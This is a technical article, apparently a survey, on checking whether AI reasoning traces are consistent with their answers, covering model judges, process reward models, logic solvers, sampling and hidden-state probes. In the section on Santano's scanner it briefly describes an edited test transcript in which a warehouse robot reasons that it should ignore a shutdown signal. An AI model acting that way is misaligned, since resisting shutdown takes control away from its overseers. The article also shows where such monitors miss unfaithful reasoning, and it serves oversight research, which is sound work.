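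Most of the flagged traces were too short to explain the answer or contained no real reasoning, and even an empty trace counted as inconsistent, so the 26% is far from a contradiction rate. Santano's scanner can't be used to estimate that rate either, because in its validation test it correctly labeled none of the five transcripts whose reasoning contradicted itself.

One of Gemini's flagged traces does look like an answer mismatch. The model had to decide which stage of its development a file of build settings came from. Its reasoning first favoured pretraining, then concluded that the question pointed "towards an evaluation context", but its answer was pretraining. However, Santano had only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left out a final return to pretraining. In that case there was no mismatch, so the flag can't be confirmed without the full trace.

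Anthropic has described a rarer mismatch in its Claude models, which it calls "answer thrashing", where the model works out one answer but keeps writing another. In one example from *Answer Thrashing*, a summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model repeatedly wrote 81.0 milliwatts after working out that the answer was 405 or 810, and wrote complaints about the error. The estimated frequency is about 0.01% of transcripts, excluding mismatches that the model never mentions. Answer thrashing was about 70% less common in Mythos Preview than in Claude Opus 4.6. The model usually recovered, so most cases are revisions under the definitions above.

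Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning is "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". This describes the overall pattern and doesn't give the share of answers that conflict with the reasoning.

A reply can also differ from its trace only in certainty. For example, the trace might end with "probably 1912, but I'm not sure" while the reply states that the year was 1912. Both give the same year, so a checker that compares only conclusions will pass the reply even though it omits the doubt. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) found a noticeable mismatch of this kind in all the reasoning models it analysed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and answers usually agreed in certainty, but often because both were overconfident. In about 40% of cases in one part of the evaluation, the model's output also referred to web searches it had not made. A checker can't detect this from the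 trace and reply alone; it needs a record of the searches the system made.

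## Checking reasoning step by step with a judge

Suppose someone asks what a member pays for an £80 jacket when members get 25% off, and a model writes this trace:

1. The jacket costs £80.
2. The discount is 25% of £80, which is £20.
3. Taking off the £15 discount leaves £65.
4. So a member pays £65.

The reply also gives £65, so a check that only compares the reply with the end of the trace will pass it. To find the error, a model judge has to read the steps. A full check has five parts:

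1. Split the trace into numbered steps.
2. Choose what the judge sees alongside each step.
3. Ask whether each step follows from what came before.
4. Ask whether any later step contradicts it without acknowledging the conflict.
5. Compare the trace's conclusion with the answer.

### Splitting the trace

Salimi and colleagues published the instructions they used to split a trace into steps in AbductionBench. If a trace numbers its own steps or gives each one a paragraph, the judge must keep those divisions. Otherwise, a new step begins wherever the model finishes one inference and starts another. The judge must copy the text exactly and count the steps. For every later question, it must return one value per step. The software rejects a reply with the wrong number of values, because a missing value would shift the verdicts after it onto the wrong steps.

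A model asked to split a solution into steps may also change the text. In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-32B insert breaks between the steps of written solutions, and it altered the text in fewer than 1% of cases. They discarded any solution whose final answer had changed. A stricter safeguard is to rejoin the steps and have software compare the result with the original trace.

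Step size also matters. If the judge flags a long paragraph, a reviewer still has to find the faulty sentence, but very short steps give the judge more chances to raise a false alarm.

### Choosing what the judge sees

| Shown to the judge | Suited to finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier steps and the step in question | A step that doesn't follow | A correction that comes later |
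| A few selected premises and the step in question | A faulty inference in a long trace | A clash with a step outside the selection |
| The whole trace | Contradictions and corrections | The exact location of an error |

Showing the judge all the earlier steps takes a lot of compute for long traces. A trace of 50 steps takes 50 calls, in which the judge processes 1,225 earlier steps in total, counting repeats. Showing it only selected premises reduces the compute, but the selection can leave out a step needed to detect the error. If the judge of step 3 in the jacket trace is given only the price from step 1, it cannot detect that step 2 gave a different discount.

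In all three cases the judge needs the question too, which AbductionBench's instructions for finding contradictions don't supply.

### Asking whether a step follows

Mittal and Arike ask their judges to score a step 1 if it follows and 0 if it doesn't. A step follows if it is a direct consequence of the earlier steps, those steps contain everything needed to derive it, and the mathematics is valid. In the jacket trace, step 3 fails this test. Step 4 passes because £65 follows from step 3, even though it is the wrong price.

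A judge can also work from a list of error types. The prompt in *NeuReasoner* (2026) lists five: wrong calculations, operations outside their valid range (such as dividing by zero), conclusions that don't follow, values that aren't in the problem, and cases dropped without proof. The judge has to quote the first faulty sentence, which makes its verdict easy to check. The prompt also limits the judge to considering whether a statement is false. This conflicts with checking for conclusions that don't follow, because a conclusion can be true without following from the previous step. A team that reuses the prompt should remove this limit.

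### Asking about unacknowledged contradictions

Salimi and colleagues' definition of an unresolved contradiction works well as an instruction. For each step, the judge returns 1 only if both of these conditions hold:

- A later step conflicts with the claim made in this one.
- The trace never acknowledges or settles the conflict.

It returns 0 if the model corrects itself or if a later step only adds detail. Backtracking is counted separately. Considering an explanation and rejecting it on the evidence counts as neither, since the model had not committed to that explanation.

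The correct output for the jacket trace is 0, 1, 0, 0. Step 2 is correct but is flagged because step 3 contradicts it. A flag therefore marks one of two conflicting steps, without showing which one is wrong. AbductionBench doesn't ask the judge for the number of the contradicting step, but doing so would let a reviewer see both.

Salimi and colleagues revised the prompts after reading random samples of their judge's output, but it is unknown how well judges follow this instruction. Their example is also doubtful. In a mystery about a stolen book, a trace names the wrong suspect in its first sentence and then interprets all the evidence to fit. No later step contradicts that sentence, so the trace has a weak premise but no contradiction under the definition. If the judge counted similar cases, AbductionBench's figures include poor reasoning as well as contradictions.

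### Comparing the conclusion with the answer

For multiple-choice questions, a judge can read the trace without seeing the reply and name the option the trace supports. Software compares that option with the one in the reply. Judges seem to agree about what a trace concludes. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) rechecked 100 cases in which one judge had found that the trace supported the correct option but the reply didn't give it. Given the same traces, GPT-4o named the same option in 86 cases, found no clear conclusion in 13 and named a different option in one. The 13 abstentions suggest that a judge should always be allowed to answer "no clear conclusion", or it will guess and create false mismatches.

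Open-ended answers need a broader comparison. Santano's reasoning consistency scanning checks whether the reasoning leads to the answer. Unlike tests of causal faithfulness, it needs only the saved transcript. The judge checks for six kinds of inconsistency in a fixed order and reports the first that fits. The last column shows how many inconsistencies the scanner caught with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge.

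| Kind of inconsistency | Meaning | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Absent reasoning | The text restates or introduces the question without reasoning about it | 80% |
| Contradictory reasoning | The reasoning argues in incompatible directions | 0% |
| Apparent confusion | The reasoning is incoherent and reaches no conclusion | 50% |
| Reasoning reversal | The reasoning concludes one thing and the answer commits to another | 75% |
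| Reasoning abandonment | The answer ignores specific points that the reasoning raised | 62% |
| Perfunctory reasoning | The reasoning is too thin to have produced the answer | 83% |

Santano measured these rates on 60 transcripts from a test of whether models seek power or resist shutdown. Fifteen were consistent, 32 had one of the six faults, eight had no answer to check, and five were borderline. Santano created most of the faults by editing real transcripts. In one, a warehouse robot reasons that it should ignore a shutdown signal, but the edited answer accepts the shutdown. Each kind of fault has only four to seven clear examples, so the rate for each kind is very rough.

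With Opus as the judge, overall precision was 96% and recall was 71%. Recall depended heavily on the judge, falling to 63% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 39% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Santano picked Opus based on its results on these same transcripts, so its figures are probably somewhat too high.

The scanner is useful for finding answers that depart from the reasoning, but it can't replace checking each step for contradictions. It also needs access to the reasoning trace, and Santano had to drop GPT-5.4 because its default settings produced no visible reasoning. The scanner runs on Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, a tool for analysing transcripts. Inspect Scout can also compare a scanner's verdicts with human labels, so a team can repeat the validation on its own data.

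### How well judges find a planted error

Mittal and Arike's benchmark, C2-Faith, measures both detection and false alarms. They started with PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions to competition problems, with 800,000 steps labelled by people. They kept 450 solutions in which annotators had marked every step as correct and useful. These had 8 to 30 steps, with a median of 13.

A language model rewrote one middle step in each solution so that it sounded natural but no longer followed, for example by reversing an inequality, swapping two quantities or applying the wrong rule. The other steps stayed the same. Three judges then did two tasks. In the single-step task, they saw the earlier steps and decided whether the next one followed. In the full-chain task, they read the whole solution and named the first faulty step, or reported that there was none. Mittal and Arike repeated both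 tasks with the original solutions to count false alarms.

| Judge | Single step: caught | Single step: sound ones flagged | Full chain: caught | Full chain: exact step named | Full chain: sound ones flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

The best judge, o4-mini, flagged 94.2% of the altered solutions but identified the faulty step in only 68.0%. It also flagged 40.4% of the sound solutions. These false alarms are a bigger problem when flawed traces are less common than sound ones, as they usually are. If 100 of 1,000 traces were flawed, o4-mini would flag 94 of them and 364 of the 900 sound traces. Only 21% of its flags would be correct, and 15% would identify the faulty step.

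Some of the detections were probably accidental, since a judge that flags 40.4% of sound solutions will flag some altered ones for the wrong reason. This would help explain why all three judges tended to point to a step that was too early, by an average of 1.2 steps for o4-mini. Mittal and Arike suggest that the judges stop at the first suspicious step instead of reading on.

Checking each step in a separate call doesn't solve the problem, because false alarms accumulate across steps as they do across an answer's claims. With a false-alarm rate of 10.4% per step, about 76% of sound 13-step traces would get at least one flag if the errors were independent. The real figure is probably lower, but o4-mini might still do worse this way than by reading the whole trace.

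The prompts may cause some of the false positives. The inputs that Mittal and Arike describe include the steps but not the question, so a sound step that takes a number straight from the question could look unsupported. They tried only one prompt for each task, so a team should test whether adding the question lowers the false positive rate.

The judges caught errors in symbols more often than errors in words. In the single-step task, o4-mini caught 93% of changed numbers and 95% of changed operators, but only 81% of the 37 steps with more extensive rewording. When it missed an error, its explanation was often just that the step was a valid next move. Arguments in ordinary prose may therefore be harder to check than these mathematical solutions.

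Of the altered steps, 79.8% were caught by all three judges, and Mittal and Arike estimate that combining the judges could raise detection above 98%. Accepting a flag from any judge would also mean accepting every judge's false alarms. Requiring all three to agree would reduce false alarms, though the researchers didn't measure by how much, and would miss about a fifth of the errors.

Planted errors may also be easier for a judge to detect than natural ones. In C2-Faith, the steps after an altered step still follow from the original version, so they conflict with the change. A model that makes a real mistake usually builds on it, as in step 4 of the jacket trace, so the later steps often don't conflict with the error. The full-chain detection rates may therefore overstate how often a judge would catch natural errors.

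Another test removed steps instead of changing them. The judges rated from 0 to 4 how much of the necessary reasoning was present. With 70% of the middle steps removed, their average scores were 2.9 to 3.3, compared with a reference score of 2.2. The reference scores are not human judgments, since they came from GPT-4.1, which could see the missing steps. The gap still suggests that a judge may fill in missing reasoning and then score the trace as if it had included that reasoning.

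### Process reward models

A process reward model is trained to score each reasoning step. Developers use these models to reward good steps in training and to choose the best of several solutions, but the scores can also be used to locate errors. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the model estimates the probability that the reasoning is valid up to each step, and the first step where this probability falls below 0.5 is the predicted error. If the probability never falls below 0.5, the model predicts that the whole solution is correct.

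Some models' scores are not probabilities, so the cut-off may have to be chosen using labelled data. Sun and colleagues chose a cut-off for each subject using 40 solutions, half of them flawed. That sample is small, so the cut-off that works best on it may not work best on other solutions.

Labelling steps for training takes a lot of work, and researchers disagree about how far automatic methods can replace it. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, a model trained on automatically guessed step labels did very badly at locating errors, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, trained with large-scale step supervision, did best. But *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) used a language model's own evaluations instead of human labels to train a model that beat a prompted judge at locating errors by 8 to 14 points.

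### ProcessBench and errors outside mathematics

The usual test of such models is *ProcessBench* (2024), which has 3,400 solutions to mathematical problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions. Experts marked the earliest error in each solution or confirmed that there was none, and a detector must do the same. The test stops at the earliest error because later steps may follow correctly from a wrong result, which leaves annotators with no clear rule for labelling them.

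The experts also found errors in 3.5% of the solutions with correct final answers for the school problems and 51.8% for the hardest set, so checking answers alone becomes less informative as problems get harder.

ProcessBench reports a score called F1, but it isn't the F1 of precision and recall. If *E* is the share of flawed solutions where the detector names the exact step, and *C* is the share of sound solutions it passes, then:

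score = 2*EC* / (*E* + *C*)

A detector that passes everything or flags everything scores zero. For o4-mini's full-chain results in C2-Faith, *E* is 68.0% and *C* is 59.6%, so the formula gives 63.5%. The score doesn't depend on the proportion of flawed solutions, so it doesn't measure what share of a detector's flags would be right in use.

Sun and colleagues tested 13 process reward models and 11 prompted language models on ProcessBench and on LSR-Ben, their own collection of 3,595 solutions in science and logic. Three annotators checked each solution, and the researchers dropped about 15%, including those on which no two annotators agreed and those with a wrong final answer but no marked error. The table gives the ProcessBench-style score on both benchmarks. "Thinking" means that the judge reasoned at length before giving its verdict.

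| Detector | Type | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, thinking | Prompted judge | 84.4% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Prompted judge | 83.4% | 63.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | Prompted judge | 81.0% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.5, thinking | Prompted judge | 80.1% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Prompted judge | 72.7% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Process reward model | 78.3% | 37.4% |
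| Universal-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 77.8% | 28.7% |
| VersaPRM | Process reward model trained beyond mathematics | 51.5% | 34.1% |

In mathematics, the best process reward models score close to the prompted judges. Outside mathematics, their scores fall by half or more, while the judges' scores fall much less. A process reward model is therefore a reasonable choice for checking mathematical traces but a poor one for a legal or medical assistant, unless it was trained on data from that field. VersaPRM, which has 8 billion parameters, came second among the process reward models on LSR-Ben despite a weak score in mathematics.

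Even the best judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash with thinking on, scored only 50.1% on formal deduction problems, where a step either follows or doesn't. These problems had the longest solutions, averaging 21 steps, which may partly explain the low score.

Process reward models and prompted judges fail in different ways. Among the four strongest of each, the reward models missed the first error in 52.7% of flawed solutions, compared with 26.6% for the judges. The judges more often flagged a sound step before the first error (28.6% versus 22.7%). GPT-5.5 without thinking was an extreme case, missing the first error in 18.1% of flawed solutions but flagging a sound step too early in 41.7%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best detector overall, correctly located the first error in about 51% of flawed solutions.

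LSR-Ben also has a category for steps that contradict the problem, such as placing John in London when the problem places him in New York. These are clear faithfulness hallucinations. On average, the four process reward models missed 51.2% of them and the four judges missed 22.1%. A checker for this kind of error should therefore compare each step with the problem, and a prompted judge is a better choice for this than a process reward model.

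### PRMBench and contradictions between steps

Unlike ProcessBench, *PRMBench* (2025) separates contradictions from other errors. It contains 6,216 problems with 83,456 labelled steps. Its developers used a language model to plant specific kinds of error in solutions, then checked the results by hand. One of its nine categories, step consistency, tests whether a detector flags a step that conflicts with another step in the same solution. Other categories cover faults such as redundant steps, circular arguments and missing conditions.

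The score is the average of two F1 scores, this time in the ordinary sense of precision and recall. One is for identifying wrong steps and the other is for identifying correct steps. A detector can therefore get a middling score without finding any wrong steps. If 15% of steps were wrong, a detector that passed every step would score 0% for wrong steps and 92% for correct ones, an average of 46%.

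The public leaderboard for PRMBench lists these results for four older process reward models:

| Model | Overall | Step consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Llemma-oprm-7B | 50.3% | 46.8% |
| MathShepherd-Mistral-7B | 47.0% | 44.5% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 36.2% | 29.1% |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 31.7% | 25.7% |

All four models did worse on contradictions than overall, and contradictions were the weakest of the nine categories for both Skywork models. When PRMBench appeared, the best model scored 68.8% overall and people scored 83.8%.

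Newer models do better on this kind of test. *MedPRMBench* (2026) applies the same scoring to medical reasoning, where GPT-5.4 leads with 75.4%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 74.6% and Claude Opus 4.5 with 73.7%. A process reward model trained for medicine caught 83.8% of the wrong steps but scored only 56.1%, because it also flagged many correct ones. These are overall scores. Contradictions were harder than average for the older models, so a team that cares about contradictions should test its judge on them separately.

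PRMBench takes its solutions from PRM800K, a dataset used to train many process reward models. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) therefore excludes those models from its PRMBench comparison. C2-Faith also draws on PRM800K and has the same limitation.

### Asking a model to review its own trace

One possible judge is the model that wrote the trace. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested whether four open models (gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B) notice when someone has altered their reasoning. The researchers altered half of the traces, placed each trace in the model's output as if the model had just written it, and asked the model whether the trace had been changed.

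Without a warning that the trace might have been altered, the models detected changes no better than chance. With a warning they did slightly better, but often not significantly, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the trace or replaced it with another model's. Looking for changes while still reasoning was usually no more accurate than looking afterwards.

The models also found changes in other models' traces about as well as in their own. A model therefore seems to have no special access to its own reasoning that helps it judge, so a team can choose whichever judge performs best on labelled traces.

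In another test, the researchers told the models that one step had been altered and how, then asked them to identify it. The models found an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on a set of general academic questions, but found a deleted or paraphrased step in less than 10%.

Many of these alterations don't make a trace inconsistent. A paraphrased step can be as sound as the original, so a judge that doesn't notice the paraphrase hasn't missed an error. The most relevant variant inserted a step that was on topic but didn't logically follow, and accuracy at detecting the change fell well below chance. A judge can spot an irrelevant step by its subject, but it has to check the logic to find a relevant step that is invalid.

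Napa and colleagues cite an earlier informal study by Cywiński and colleagues, in which models were more likely to notice edits that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision. Both studies used open models because companies don't let users insert text into the traces of the leading closed models. Newer or closed models may be better at noticing edits, but a developer shouldn't assume that a model will report a faulty step in its own trace unless it is asked to look for one.

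## Checking reasoning with formal logic, repeated sampling and model internals

A model judge can accept an invalid step because it reads well. Other checks don't depend on how a step reads to one judge. A logic solver can test whether the steps can all be true together, software can compare several traces for the same question, and a classifier can look for signs of error in the model's hidden states.

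### Translating steps into logic

A solver is a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. If no values make them all true, the set contains a contradiction. The trace about the £80 jacket can be translated like this:

| Step | Text | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The jacket costs £80. | price = 80 |
| 2 | The discount is 25% of the price. | discount = 0.25 × price |
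| 3 | Taking off the £15 discount leaves £65. | discount = 15; pays = price − discount; pays = 65 |

Steps 1 and 2 are consistent if the discount is 20, but step 3 is true only if it is 15, so the solver reports that the set is unsatisfiable. Because a solver tests all the formulas together, it also catches contradictions that appear only when three or more steps are combined, such as the claims that the parcel comes on Monday or Tuesday, that it doesn't come on Monday, and that it doesn't come on Tuesday.

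Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, apply this method to rule puzzles, biomedical questions and tax law. A language model translates each step, and the solver Z3 compares the formula with everything established so far:

1. If the established formulas contradict the new one, VeriCoT records a contradiction.
2. If they entail it, the step passes.
3. If they do neither, the language model looks for a missing premise in the question, the documents or common sense, and the solver tries again. If the step still doesn't follow, VeriCoT marks it "ungrounded".

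A step that the model can't express in logic after several attempts counts as "untranslatable".

In one example, a trace includes the inference that Charlie, born in 2005, is at most 18 in 2023. This follows only if a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, so VeriCoT adds that premise and shows it to the user. The search for premises is also a weakness, because the model may invent one to justify a step. "Members get 25% off, so everyone else pays full price" becomes valid if the model adds that only members get discounts. VeriCoT can have a model judge review the premises, but this makes it partly dependent on a judge again. The judge accepted 84% of the common-sense premises for tax law and 93% for biomedicine.

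### How a mistranslation hides or creates a contradiction

Suppose the language model gives the £15 in step 3 a new name, "member discount". The formulas then allow a discount of 20 and a member discount of 15, so the solver finds no contradiction. Translation errors can also cause false alarms in a sound trace. If the trace ends with "so the jacket costs a member £60" and the model writes "price = 60", the formula contradicts "price = 80" although the text is consistent. Keeping both halves of "the discount is £15; no, it is £20" also causes a false alarm.

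An example from VeriCoT shows how easily a formula can differ from the sentence a reader has in mind. Its premise says only that Charlie is at most 18, so a claim that Charlie is at most 15 doesn't contradict it, because an age of ten satisfies both limits. Feng and colleagues say the solver would report a contradiction, but VeriCoT would label the step ungrounded unless it also had a premise that someone born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023.

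*Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) describes false alarms and missed errors caused by mistranslation in reasoning about computer programs. In that setting, a translation error only wastes time because a separate verifier checks the final result, whereas a reasoning trace about tax law has no such check.

A formula can also run without error and still have the wrong meaning. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) therefore reports both the share of translations that run and the share that give the right answer. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) tests translated theorems by substituting numbers and checks for vacuous theorems, which hold trivially, for instance because their assumptions can't all be true. These tests found mistakes that every model judge had missed, but they work only for statements that software can evaluate numerically and for complete proofs.

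In tests on legal reasoning, *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that language models sometimes reported "entailment" or "contradiction" as a solver's verdict when running the code gave "neutral". The checking software should therefore call the solver itself and save its output.

### How many traces VeriCoT can verify

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on traces by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fourth column below follows from their published figures.

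| Dataset | Traces that passed | Correct answers among those that passed | Correct answers among those that failed | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (rule puzzles) | 45.2% | 94.1% | about 61% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 25.3% | 84.3% | about 80% | 81.4% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | about 79% | 80.0% |

For rule puzzles, whether a reasoning trace passes the check is a useful guide to whether its answer is right. In biomedicine and tax law, most traces fail, and their answers are almost as likely to be right as those of traces that pass.

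The third column, which the paper calls "precision", does not measure the share of flags that are right. The evaluation judged final answers, not individual steps, so VeriCoT's recall and false positive rate for contradictions are unknown. If a trace fails verification but reaches a correct answer, it may contain a real error, or VeriCoT may have mistranslated it.

Most failures were ungrounded steps. Without the search for premises, between 0.6% and 3.3% of traces passed, because people and models leave much unstated. Having the model rewrite its failed traces using VeriCoT's feedback mainly made the reasoning easier to verify. The pass rate for rule puzzles rose to 60.1%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. On the other two datasets, accuracy rose by 0.6 and 1.4 points.

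A team can also use formal checks only where such checks work well, such as on sums, dates and explicit rules. *VeryTrace* (2026) turns a trace into separate claims, checks some with ordinary software and gives others to a language model.

### Comparing several traces

If a model answers the same question several times and its reasoning changes each time, the answer is less trustworthy. Older methods compare only the answers. RACE, which Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, also compares the traces. It takes the model's main response and five more, and a small trained model reduces each trace to the steps that lead to the answer. RACE then adds up four signals:

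| Signal | What RACE measures | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning consistency | How strongly the other traces contradict each main step, according to an entailment classifier | The traces disagree |
| Answer uncertainty | How widely the sampled answers spread over different meanings | The answers vary |
| Reasoning–answer alignment | How uncertain a language model is about the sampled answers after reading the main steps | The steps don't point to the answers |
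| Internal coherence | The share of names and other entities in the full trace that are missing from the reduced one | The trace wandered |

Answer uncertainty is the entropy of the extra answers. If all five are £60, it is 0. If three are £60 and two are £65, it is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.67, before an adjustment for how similar the answers in each group are. Reasoning consistency counts more for steps the answer relies on heavily.

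In one of the paper's examples, three of four responses answer New York City, but their traces reach it by different steps and include unsupported claims. A method that compares only answers would detect few problems.

The table gives AUROCs for two reasoning models, with the best answer-only method in each case.

| Questions | QwQ-32B, answers only | QwQ-32B, RACE | DeepSeek-R1, answers only | DeepSeek-R1, RACE |
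|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.782 | 0.810 | 0.754 | 0.767 |
| TriviaQA | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.816 | 0.831 |
| NQ-Open | 0.725 | 0.763 | 0.667 | 0.730 |
| SQuAD | 0.803 | 0.774 | 0.883 | 0.890 |

Across six reasoning models and four datasets, RACE beat the best answer-only method in 23 of 24 cases, by about three points on average. Most of its performance comes from comparing the steps across traces. On HotpotQA, this signal alone scored 0.798 for one model, the same as all four signals combined, while internal coherence alone was close to chance for every model tested. Reducing the traces also matters, because adding a comparison of the raw traces to an answer-only method usually made it worse.

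In a timing test, generating and checking the extra responses took 49% longer than generating one response, compared with 41% for an answer-only method. The test generated the responses in parallel, so the extra computation is larger than the extra time.

These scores measure how well RACE predicts factually wrong answers. Two traces can disagree without either one containing an unresolved contradiction. RACE can therefore flag an answer as suspicious, but someone still has to read the main trace to see whether it contradicts itself.

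### Errors that repeat

If a model wrongly takes £15 off the price of the jacket in every run, all the traces agree and the answer uncertainty is zero. A sampling check then gives this wrong answer the same score as the model's most reliable correct answers.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared how well self-consistent and varying errors can be detected on short factual questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all gave an answer with the same meaning. For the four models tested, a method based on the entropy of answers had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. A score below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, can occur because many correct answers vary a little between samples, whereas self-consistent errors don't.

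Larger models made far fewer errors that varied across samples but about as many that repeated, so repeated sampling misses a larger share of their errors. The study used Llama and Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters, which are old by late 2026.

A different model is more likely to reveal an error that the first model makes consistently. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Tan and colleagues had a second model process the answer and trained a probe, a small classifier, on the second model's hidden states. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, a probe on that model's own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a probe on Llama-3.1-70B's hidden states raised this to 0.879.

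### Chain-of-thought prompting hides some of the cues

Asking a model to reason step by step usually makes its answers more accurate, but it can make the remaining errors harder to detect. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared eight detectors with and without such prompts, across four models, four datasets and three prompt styles. The detectors' AUROC was lower with the prompts in 440 of 768 comparisons (57%).

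One model gave a wrong answer when asked for the actor Walter Matthau's first film, but said it had relied on sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia. Its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Repeated sampling still gave a clue, because 3 of 15 samples in one test named the right film, *The Kentuckian*.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that consistency methods are more robust than asking a model to assess itself, but their counts only partly support this. The AUROC fell in 71% of comparisons for a version of SelfCheckGPT that prompts a model to compare the samples, and in 50% for EigenScore, which compares the samples' hidden states. But it fell in 58% for a version of SelfCheckGPT that uses an entailment classifier to compare the samples, about the same as the overall rate. The counts also don't show how large the drops were.

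On a set of school science questions, step-by-step prompting cut Llama-3.1-8B's error rate from 9.5% to 2.3%, while the AUROC of a detector based on token probabilities fell from 0.860 to 0.774. Fewer errors probably went undetected, even though the detector became worse at telling errors from correct answers. A team that turns on reasoning should still choose a new detector threshold, because a given score no longer indicates the same chance of error.

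### Following a trace as the model writes it

A detector that reads hidden states can score each reasoning step while the model is still writing. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains two probes. The first estimates whether the current step introduces a false or unsupported claim. The second estimates whether the reasoning so far has come to depend on such claims, so its score can fall again if the model corrects itself. Both probes use an average of the current step's hidden states, weighted toward later tokens.

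Claude 4.5 labelled more than 200,000 steps for training and testing, and people checked a sample. The AUROC for single steps was 0.878 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.867 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.933 for a small version of DeepSeek-R1. For the whole trace, judged at its last step, it was 0.727, 0.811 and 0.922 respectively. Accuracy on Llama's traces was 78%, only slightly better than flagging every trace, since about 73% of its final answers were hallucinated.

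The main attraction of streaming is early warning, but the method is weakest early in the reasoning. In the first third of Llama's traces, the step probe caught 31% to 34% of the faulty steps, compared with over 80% in the last third. The score for the reasoning so far also rises quickly after an error but falls only after several correct steps. A system that stopped the model as soon as this score was high could therefore interrupt a correction already under way.

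### Shallow steps and faulty backtracking

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, look for patterns across a finished trace. Their Reasoning Score measures how much the model's next-token predictions change in its later layers:

1. At several late layers, the software converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token.
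2. It measures how far each set of probabilities differs from the final layer's.
3. It averages the differences over the layers and over all the tokens in the step.

The researchers interpret a low score as a sign of shallow pattern-matching and a very high one as a sign of overthinking. To test this, they added irrelevant remarks to school mathematics problems. Steps where the remarks misled the model scored lower than other steps, as expected.

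Scores varied more across the early steps of traces with hallucinations. In the later steps of these traces, the model also attended more to earlier steps with unusually low or high scores. Sun and colleagues call this incorrect backtracking, because the model returns to a bad step instead of a good one. In one trace, the model reached a correct intermediate result and then lost it through incorrect backtracking. In overthinking steps, high scores tended to occur with less predictable text.

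The attention measure classifies the lowest-scoring quarter of steps in every trace as shallow, so even a perfect trace has shallow steps. The useful signal is how strongly later steps attend to them.

The detector combines these patterns with the average score. For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, it did better than GPT-4o as a judge in mathematics (AUROC 0.798 versus 0.751) and on questions that combine several facts (0.736 versus 0.712), but worse in science (0.653 versus 0.705). Like the streaming probes, it works only with access to the model's internal calculations.

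### Traces written after the answer is settled

In May 2026, Li and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning matches its internal answer at each step, using nine open models and seven sets of reasoning problems. After each step, they used the model's hidden states to estimate the probability of the correct answer, and counted the model as committed to that answer if the probability exceeded 0.3. On average, this measure agreed with whether the answer had appeared in the text yet on 61.9% of steps.

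The researchers sorted 168,302 mismatch events into five types:

| Type | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated steps | 58.0% | The trace continues, but the internal answer signal barely changes |
| Hidden reasoning | 19.9% | The signal jumps without a matching change in the text |
| Contradictory states | 15.5% | The signal and the text disagree strongly |
| Silent error correction | 5.2% | They disagree for a while, then agree again |
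| Premature convergence | 1.4% | The signal settles at least two steps before the text gives the answer |

So the usual failure was that the model had already reached an answer and kept writing plausible steps. The "contradictory states" are also disagreements between the internal signal and the text, not between two written steps. A solver or judge that reads only the trace could miss all five types. The types overlap, so the percentages are not shares of separate causes. In one large sample, 68.4% of the unfaithful steps met the criteria for more than one type.

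When Li and colleagues replaced the text of steps that consisted only of the most common type, accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, so those steps evidently contributed little to the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that models often switch to a stable answer in a single step, well before they stop reasoning. Stopping at that step shortened traces by up to 55% with little effect on accuracy.

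How early a model settles on an answer depends on the task. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that models often had the answer from the start on easier questions but needed the written reasoning on harder ones. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), small Qwen models solved school mathematics problems step by step. They could give the answer after the first step for fewer than 5% of the problems they eventually got right.

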